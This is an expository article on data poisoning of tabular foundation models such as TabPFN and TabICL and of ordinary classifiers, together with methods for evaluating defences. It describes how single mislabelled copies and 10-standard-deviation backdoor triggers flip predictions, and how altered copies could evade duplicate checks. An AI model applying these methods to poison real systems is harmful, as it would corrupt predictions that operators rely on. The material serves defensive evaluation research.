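TabICL turns each row into a vector, a list of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts the target's vector by comparing it with the context. A small network then uses the adjusted vector to predict a class. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, a May 2026 preprint by Biloš and colleagues, found that a simple rule closely matches the result. The rule averages the vectors of each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest to the target's vector. Its accuracy on 49 datasets was 85.4%, compared with 86.4% for TabICL.

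In Alparslan's experiments, one bad row among 2,400 hardly moved the class averages, so this rule alone would suggest that it has very little effect. But in the cases that flipped, one copy turned the target's own vector by about 39 degrees, towards the average of the wrong class. Of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target in this internal space, about one carried the wrong label before the attack and about 21 did afterwards.

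The version of TabPFN that Alparslan tested ends with a weighted vote. Each context row gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the label with more than half of the total weight wins. The table shows the average split of the vote for targets that flipped.

| Source of weight | Before the attack (later flipped by one copy) | With one copy | With three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies | 0% | 31% | 72% |
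| Genuine rows with the wrong label for the target | 11% | 45% | 24% |
| Genuine rows with the right label for the target | 89% | 23% | 4% |

The single copy flips the prediction because it adds its own vote and also changes the genuine rows' weights relative to one another. If it had only added its vote, it would have taken 31% of the weight, and the genuine rows would have shared the remaining 69% in their old proportions. The wrong label would then have had about 39% of the weight, too little to flip the prediction.

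Limiting how much weight any one row can have in the final vote would not be enough on these averages, because the wrong label would still win by 45% to 23% even if the defender removed the copy's vote entirely. The defender has to remove a suspicious row before the model reads the context. These figures are averages over many targets, and Alparslan observed the weights without intervening in them, so the idea still needs a direct test.

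### Tests on average accuracy miss the attack

TabPFN copes well with random errors in its context. Hu and Ghelichi mislabelled up to 35% of 6,000 rows at random, and the AUC remained high. Zhang and colleagues found that the model did better than local averaging methods on classification problems with heavy label noise. Yet a single mislabelled copy, well under 1% of the context, flips most of the predictions it targets. Random errors are scattered and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker places the error where it will change the targeted prediction. Good results under random label noise are therefore no evidence that a model resists targeted poisoning.

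Untargeted attacks on the context have been fairly weak so far. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of "hubs", the context rows closest on average to all the others. On 24 datasets, this lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2. Inserting a mislabelled row at the centre of a class made almost no difference, possibly because such a row is not an exact copy of any other row.

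They also refitted two ordinary models on the same poisoned rows. A small neural network lost 2.8 points under the hub attack, and they take the gap between it and the pretrained models as evidence that those models have their own weakness. But XGBoost, which doesn't predict by comparing rows, lost 4.8 points, more than either pretrained model. The uncertainty ranges also overlap. The hub attack therefore looks more like a general problem for flexible models than one specific to learning from context.

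### Backdoors and boundary rows in network traffic

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tested context attacks on two tables of network traffic, where the task is to separate malicious traffic from benign. CIC-IDS2017 has 75 usable features, and N-BaIoT, which records traffic from internet-connected devices, has 114. Each context contained 2,000 rows, half of them malicious.

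In the backdoor attack, the attacker set certain features of some context rows to 10 standard deviations above the mean, labelled those rows benign, and then gave malicious traffic the same feature values. With 10 poisoned rows on CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of this traffic as benign, and TabICL nearly 100%. On N-BaIoT, both models classified close to 100% of it as benign. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99% even when the attacker poisoned 20% of the context, so routine monitoring would not have revealed the attack.

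The researchers varied the poisoned share from zero upwards but did not report the success rate at zero for the two pretrained models. That control matters because trigger values of 10 standard deviations are so unusual that they might change some predictions even with a clean context. The trigger alone did not work on XGBoost, but a tree responds only to which side of a split a value falls on, so this result is weak evidence about the other models.

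XGBoost's accuracy stayed at 99.8% and the backdoor never worked on it, but Nassiri and colleagues trained it on clean data in both the label-flip and backdoor tests. They describe it as a negative control. The result shows only that a model that never sees the poison is unaffected, not that trees resist poisoning. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors succeeded against XGBoost. A fair comparison would train XGBoost on the same poisoned rows, as Biloš and colleagues did for their attacks.

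Label flips without a trigger did less harm. With 20% of labels flipped, TabPFN-2.5 was still about 99% accurate on both tables, while TabICL fell to 88% on CIC-IDS2017 and 87% on N-BaIoT. TabICL's results varied widely between the five runs.

A third attack used only genuine, correctly labelled rows. The attacker filled up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class, aiming to make the model misplace the boundary between classes. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even on the 10% of test rows nearest to the opposite class.

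This is only partly reassuring. The researchers measured closeness before standardising the columns, so features with large values, such as byte counts, probably determined which rows counted as close. Those rows may not have been near the boundary that the models used. All three models also classified more than 99% of rows correctly before the attack, which suggests that the classes are well separated, as in an easy toy dataset. The researchers caution that other ways of choosing rows might do more harm.

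### Checking the context before each prediction

Alparslan proposes a simple check for poisoned rows. Before each prediction, the operator looks for context rows with exactly the same features as the row to predict, and raises an alarm if there are any. The check found every poisoned row in his experiments, but this was guaranteed because every poisoned row copied those features exactly.

The false alarm rate is more informative. Without an attack, the check flagged 2% of rows on average. Most tables had almost no alarms, but the rate was 9% on spambase, 19% on a table of wines and 29% on mammography. Even 2% can be too high. If one prediction in 10,000 is under attack, an operator would investigate about 200 false alarms for each real one.

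N-BaIoT would be harder still. Nassiri and colleagues first removed about 41% of its rows as exact duplicates, so more than 41% of the original rows had an identical copy elsewhere in the table. A check against the full table would flag nearly all of them. A check against a context of 2,000 sampled rows would flag fewer.

An alarm raised only when duplicates have different labels would miss attacks on most targets, because they have no genuine duplicate to conflict with the attacker's copy. Genuine duplicates do offer some protection. One copy from the attacker flipped none of the 17 targets that had a correctly labelled duplicate, and five copies flipped only those with three duplicates or fewer. Removing duplicates, a routine step in data preparation, could therefore make some rows easier to attack.

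A range check is a better defence against the backdoor. An operator could reject any row with values far outside the column's normal range, and could apply the same rule to incoming traffic, because the trigger has to appear there too. The check would catch a value of 10 standard deviations in many columns, though less reliably in heavily skewed ones such as payment amounts. Nassiri and colleagues also list weaker triggers, which add between 0.25 and 8 standard deviations, but they do not report success rates by strength, so it is unclear whether an attacker could stay within the normal range and still succeed.

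Another approach limits the influence of every row without trying to find the bad ones. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) splits the labelled rows among several copies of the model, has the copies vote on labels for synthetic rows, and adds random noise to the vote. The synthetic rows then replace the original context. Each original row can affect only one copy's votes, as in Deep Partition Aggregation.

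This method was designed for privacy and was not tested as a defence against poisoning, but its guarantee applies to both. At a privacy setting of 1, one row can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, ignoring a tiny extra term, and three rows by about 20. At a setting of 10, the limit for one row is about 22,000, which is too high to offer useful protection. On five small tables, the average accuracy across the two classes was 77% without protection, 71% at a setting of 10, and 56% at a setting of 1. Guessing would give 50%, so the setting with a useful guarantee left the model little better than chance on these tables, although it might do better on larger ones.

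These checks don't help if the attacker can delete his row afterwards and nobody kept a record. Alparslan therefore also recommends restricting who can write to the table and logging the context used for each prediction.

### What slightly altered copies would test

An attacker who knows about the duplicate check can evade it by changing the last decimal of one value. Alparslan acknowledges this and leaves such attacks to future work. The operator could search for near-duplicates, but would have to decide how similar two rows must be to count.

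A near-duplicate check could fail on a two-dimensional toy plot but work on a wide table. Suppose the context has 2,400 genuine rows with independent Gaussian columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds a copy of the target row with every value shifted by 0.1. With two columns, the copy lies 0.14 from a target near the centre, and about 24 genuine rows are closer, so any check that caught the copy would also flag those rows. With 100 columns, the copy lies 1.0 from a typical target, but the nearest genuine row is about 11 away. An operator could flag everything within a distance of 3 and hardly ever raise a false alarm. Real columns are usually related, so most tables will fall somewhere between these cases.

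On a wide table, however, the attacker can do better by leaving the informative columns alone and making large changes to columns the model barely uses. The altered row may then be far from the target by ordinary distance but close to it in the model's internal representation. Hu and Ghelichi's results suggest that TabPFN pays little attention to random columns, which helps accuracy but might make this attack easier.

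A test should therefore include two series of altered copies, one with small changes in every column and one with larger changes in the least informative columns. For each size of change, the researcher would report how many predictions flip and how many genuine rows a check would have to flag to catch the copy. The same altered rows with correct labels would serve as the control. A two-column toy dataset would also fill a gap, because Alparslan's narrowest table has four columns and none of these studies tried the copied-row attack on data that a reader could plot.

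Both November studies are preprints that other groups have had little time to check. Alparslan's results cover only numerical tables with two classes, and he kept only tables on which both pretrained models already performed well. Nassiri and colleagues used two tables from a single field. The studies also tested different versions of TabPFN, so a difference between their results may come from the model as well as the attack.

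## Deciding whether the finding persists

### Four measures of harm and protection

A test on new data needs four error rates, all measured on clean test rows that the attack did not use. E₀ is the undefended model's error without an attack, and E₁ is its error under attack. D₀ and D₁ are the same two rates with the defence in place.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Added error | E₁ − E₀ |
| Share of the damage removed | (E₁ − D₁) / (E₁ − E₀) |
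| Cost without an attack | D₀ − E₀ |
| Fragility gap | D₁ under the best adaptive attack − D₁ under the original attack |

On the Enron emails, Suya and colleagues measured an unfiltered error of 2.9% without an attack and 34.8% under attack. When the data was filtered with the sphere and slab rules, the two rates were 3.2% and 28.8%. The filter therefore removed only 19% of the 31.9 points of error that the attack added, and it raised the error without an attack by 0.3 points.

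E₁ and D₁ should each come from whichever attack hurts that model most, because the strongest attack depends on the data. Goldblum and colleagues note that Witches' Brew was the best targeted attack on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope beat it on the higher-dimensional Tiny-ImageNet. The researcher should choose the most harmful attack using validation rows, then measure its harm on test rows. Choosing it on the test rows exaggerates the harm, since the highest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

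The fragility gap measures how much a defence relied on the attacker not knowing about it. For the loss filter of Koh and colleagues, the gap between the older min-max attack and the improved one was at least 13.7 points. A small gap can mean that the defence is sound or that the original attack had already beaten it, so the gap is informative only alongside the share removed.

Looking only at the percentage points of error that poisoning adds can hide a large relative change. Poisoning raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points on the digits 6 and 9 and by 3.2 on the Adult census table, but it multiplied the number of mistakes by ten on the digits and by only 1.15 on Adult. Suya and colleagues suggest that this ratio may matter more where security is critical.

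### When the attack does almost nothing

The share of damage removed is the error a defence removes divided by the error the poisoning added, so it becomes meaningless as the added error approaches zero. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, assigning random wrong labels to 20% of the clothing images used for training lowered a random forest's accuracy by 0.2 points, or four of the 2,000 test images. By chance, a defence could have scored 50% by correcting two of those four images, or −100% by getting four more wrong. The drop in accuracy was also smaller than with 5% or 10% wrong labels, which suggests that most of it was noise.

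Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning, in which many devices or firms train a model together without pooling their data (*Decoding FL Defenses*, 2025). About 30% of the papers tested only on handwritten digits, which Khan and colleagues call an intrinsically robust dataset.

A test therefore needs a minimum added error, below which the researcher does not interpret the share. The poisoning budget is a natural minimum, and Suya and colleagues use it to define an effective attack. When the budget is small, an added error of that size is too low to measure reliably, so a minimum of five percentage points is safer on tests of ordinary size.

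### Success rates for targeted attacks and backdoors

For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of chosen inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it is the share of test rows with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class, excluding rows that already belong to that class. The same formulas apply with success rates in place of error rates, but clean accuracy has to be reported alongside them.

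A defence can look excellent if a paper reports only the attack's success rate or only the model's accuracy on clean data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 backdoor defences on images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a defence called AIBD cut the average attack success rate to 0% when the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, but the defended model classified only 3.5% of clean images correctly. Another defence, BadExpert, kept clean accuracy at 81%, but 67% of the triggers still worked. The study used each defence's default settings, so better tuning might have improved these results.

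With no poison in the training data, the success rate was below 1% for every defence, so the higher rates come from the poison and not from the trigger alone.

Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score to compare results across datasets. For each experiment, they average a defence's success rates over the datasets, then take the mean distance of the rates from that average. Success rates of 10% on a toy dataset and 90% on a tabular dataset give a score of 40, while 90% on both gives 0. A low score means the results are consistent, but they can be consistently bad. Of the three defences with scores near zero, two left almost no clean accuracy on the largest dataset, and the third failed completely on it.

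*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* recommends judging an attack on the targets that are hardest to poison and concentrating defences on the easiest, because averages hide differences between targets. A test of a defence should therefore report the attack's success rate on the easiest targets separately.

### Verdicts fixed in advance

Before running the test, the researcher writes down the finding, its opposite and a numerical threshold for each. For example, if the finding on toy data is that a filter fails, failing could mean removing at most 25% of the damage, and working could mean removing at least 75%. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but setting them in advance stops the researcher from adjusting them to suit the result.

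| Verdict | Rule for the finding "the filter fails" |
|---|---|
| Persists | The whole 95% interval for the share removed is at or below 25% |
| Disappears | The whole interval lies between 25% and 75% |
| Reverses | The whole interval is at or above 75% |
| Cannot be judged | The attack adds less than the minimum, or the interval crosses a line |

If the finding is that a filter works, the first and third rules swap places. If the finding ranks two filters, the thresholds apply to the difference between their shares, for example 10 percentage points in either direction.

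A verdict that a filter works is always provisional, because a new attack can overturn it.

### Test rows and repeated runs

The standard error of a measured error rate e on n test rows is √(e(1 − e)/n). With 1,000 rows and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rows.

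Testing both models on the same rows gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their error rates. Suppose that the model trained without the filter misclassifies 15% of 1,000 test rows and the model trained with it misclassifies 10%. If each model had its own test set of 1,000 rows, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points. On the same rows, it would fall to about 0.7 points if the filtered model made mistakes only on rows that the unfiltered model also got wrong.

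Results can also vary between runs with different random seeds. Abad and colleagues repeated one backdoor experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but success rates fluctuated so strongly for more than half of them that the same defence could have looked good or bad in a single run.

### Datasets are the units of replication

If a filter fails in 100 runs with different seeds on one table, that is strong evidence about that table, but it does not show that the filter fails on others. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, says that the sample size in a comparison across datasets is the number of datasets, because repeated random splits of one dataset overlap and are not independent. *Time for a change* (2016) describes the usual procedure of averaging the runs within each dataset and then running one test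 on the averages. Datasets can overlap too. The digit pairs 1 and 7, 4 and 9, and 6 and 9 come from one collection of images, so they are closer to one dataset than to three.

The simplest test is the sign test, which gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the defence were as likely to fail as to succeed on each dataset. The two-sided p-value is about 0.02 if the defence fails on 9 of 10 datasets, and about 0.11, which is weak evidence, if it fails on 8. Demšar's table of critical values lists 5 out of 5 and 7 out of 8 as significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-values are 0.06 and 0.07, so it is better to calculate them. No result on five datasets can reach the 5% level, and on six the defence has to fail every time.

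Nine failures in 10 is a significant result, but the share of similar tables on which the defence fails could still be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Ten datasets are also often too few to detect a real effect. If the defence truly fails on 80% of tables, a test on ten has only a 38% chance of reaching significance, compared with 80% for a test on twenty.

Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the size of each difference. The researcher ranks the differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Suppose a filter does worse than random removal on 8 of 10 tables. If the two exceptions have the smallest differences, the p-value is about 0.01. If they have the two largest, the result is not significant. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) recommends the same test and attributes many problems with the more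 common t-test to samples of twenty datasets or fewer.

Some researchers count only the datasets on which the difference is significant by itself. Demšar objects that if one method beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, the wins together could not be luck, even if no single difference was significant.

Testing several filters raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, it is 23%. Holm's procedure, which Demšar describes, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. With five filters, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, so 9 failures in 10 would no longer be enough.

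### Setting the threshold without the answers

The researcher must set the filter's threshold as a real defender would, without knowing which rows are poisoned. One way is to remove the same share of rows, such as 5%, from every dataset. Another is to take a small sample that someone has checked by hand and choose the threshold that removes 5% of it. A third is to simulate attacks on a few datasets, choose the threshold that works best there, and use it unchanged to judge the defence on different datasets. Choosing the threshold with the lowest validation error is risky if the validation rows come from the same source as the training rows, because they may also be poisoned.

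To compare rival defences fairly, researchers should either use default settings for every defence or spend the same effort tuning each one, as Abad and colleagues recommend in their guidelines. The attacker should know the final threshold.

### Choosing the tables before seeing results

A researcher who tries 30 tables and reports only the ten most interesting can support almost any conclusion. The safest course is to use every table in a published benchmark, or to write down selection rules and apply them before running an attack.

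Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks. Each dataset had to have a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training rows, data that did not start out as images or another non-tabular format, and rows suited to a random split. Two tables common in poisoning studies would probably fail these rules. The breast cancer table has 569 rows, which leaves 379 for training if a third are held out for testing. Musk2 has many rows per molecule, so a random split is unsuitable.

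Erickson and colleagues also found that datasets with the same name and source often had different preprocessing, features or even targets. Comparing a new result on "spambase" with a published one may therefore be invalid unless both studies used the same version.

According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), TabArena fixes every split before anyone evaluates a model, and its curators tried to remove duplicate rows and mislabelled targets. This is good practice for comparing models, but removing duplicates may make a filter that handles them poorly look better than it is. A poisoning test should therefore add a few tables in their original state. *Beyond IID* (2026) extends the same approach to rows grouped by subject or ordered in time, to smaller and larger tables, and to text and date columns. This data is closer to a live table of insurance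 claims, where poison arrives over time.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has found that a nearest-neighbour filter fails on a two-column toy dataset and wants to know whether it also fails on an insurer's 60-column table. The filter drops the 5% of rows in each class that lie farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour with the same label. The model is a linear support vector machine. The attacker has a poisoning budget of 3% and puts the poison in one tight clump per class. The team adopts the thresholds of 25% and 75% and a minimum added error of five points.

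| Test | E₀ | E₁ | D₁ | Share removed (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, 2 columns | 8% | 20% | 19% | 8% (6 to 10) | The original finding |
| Toy, 98 uninformative columns added | 9% | 27% | 27% | 0% (−2 to 2) | Persists |
| Table reduced to 2 columns | 24% | 27% | 26% | 33% (5 to 60) | Cannot be judged |
| Table reduced to 10 columns | 17% | 26% | 25% | 11% (3 to 19) | Persists |
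| Full table, 60 columns | 12% | 26% | 19% | 50% (43 to 57) | Disappears |
| Full table, random forest | 9% | 19% | 15% | 40% (32 to 48) | Disappears |

The toy dataset has 1,000 clean rows, and the wider version has 50,000 to keep 500 rows per column. The filter does not reduce the damage in the wider version either, because every poisoned row still has close neighbours in its clump. The failure does not depend on the number of columns.

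With two columns of the real table, the model already predicts so badly that the attack adds only three points of error. That is below the minimum, so the share of 33% is not evidence of an improvement over the toy data. With ten columns, the attack adds enough error to meet the minimum, and the filter fails again.

When the filter uses all 60 columns, it removes half the damage. The insurer's software rejects any record that nearly matches an earlier one. In the ten-column version, the attacker could clump the poison in those ten columns and avoid rejection by varying the other 50. With all 60 in the filter, he has to spread the poison out. To test this explanation, the team reruns the attack without the rejection rule, and the filter removes only 4% of the damage. The result may therefore not carry over to an insurer that accepts near-duplicates.

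The filter lowers the error by seven percentage points under attack, but it also raises the error from 12% to 13% when there is no attack. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worth using only if the team expects an attack of this strength in more than one training run in eight.

The team has tested one real table and nine others it had chosen in advance. It excluded two of the nine because the attack added less than five points on them. The filter fails on seven of the remaining eight tables, which gives a p-value of 0.07, so the team cannot yet say that the filter usually fails on such tables. Adding tables one at a time until the p-value falls below 0.05 would make a false alarm more likely. The team should instead run a larger second study, fixing its size before starting and allowing for some tables to be excluded.

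### Two wrong conclusions from the same example

The team nearly reported a reversal for the random forest. The first attack inserted genuine customer records with wrong labels, which raised the error to 19% without the filter but only 10% with it, so the filter seemed to remove 90% of the damage. The filter found these records easily because they lay far from other records with the same label. A colleague who had read the filter's code then chose records from the region where the two classes overlap, so that each had close neighbours with the same label as its false one. The error with the filter rose to 15%. The fragility gap was five points, and the verdict changed from "reverses" to "disappears".

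The other mistake would have been to change the number of columns and the class separation at the same time. Suppose the team had added 98 columns that each helped to separate the classes. The filtered model's error under attack would have dropped from 19% to 2%, but the undefended model's error would also have been 2%, so the filter would have made no difference. Without that comparison, the team might have concluded that the filter works in high dimensions. When the team goes back to two columns and moves the class centres much further apart, the error under attack is again 2%, with and without the filter. Greater separation is therefore enough to explain the drop, and the uninformative columns had already shown that adding columns alone does not help.

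### A checklist for published claims

Many papers leave out what a reader needs to check a claim of transfer. Of the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed, only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker and about 5% reported running time. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the federated learning papers relied on simple attacks such as label flipping. These figures come mostly from work on images, but the same questions apply to tables:

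1. Does the paper state the finding precisely enough for a new result to contradict it?
2. How much error does the attack add with no defence, on these data and this model?
3. Did the researchers rebuild the attack for the new data, and did anyone attack the defence with full knowledge of it?
4. What does the defence cost when there is no attack, in accuracy and in running time?
5. For a backdoor or targeted attack, does clean accuracy appear beside the success rate?
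6. Does the paper report errors for each class and for small groups, as well as overall?
7. Could the researchers have set the threshold without knowing which rows were poisoned?
8. Did they train the undefended model as carefully as the defended one?
9. Which properties of the data changed along with the number of columns?
10. How many independent datasets are there, who chose them, and when?
11. Do the intervals reflect differences between datasets, or only between random seeds?
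12. Are the code and the exact versions of the datasets public?
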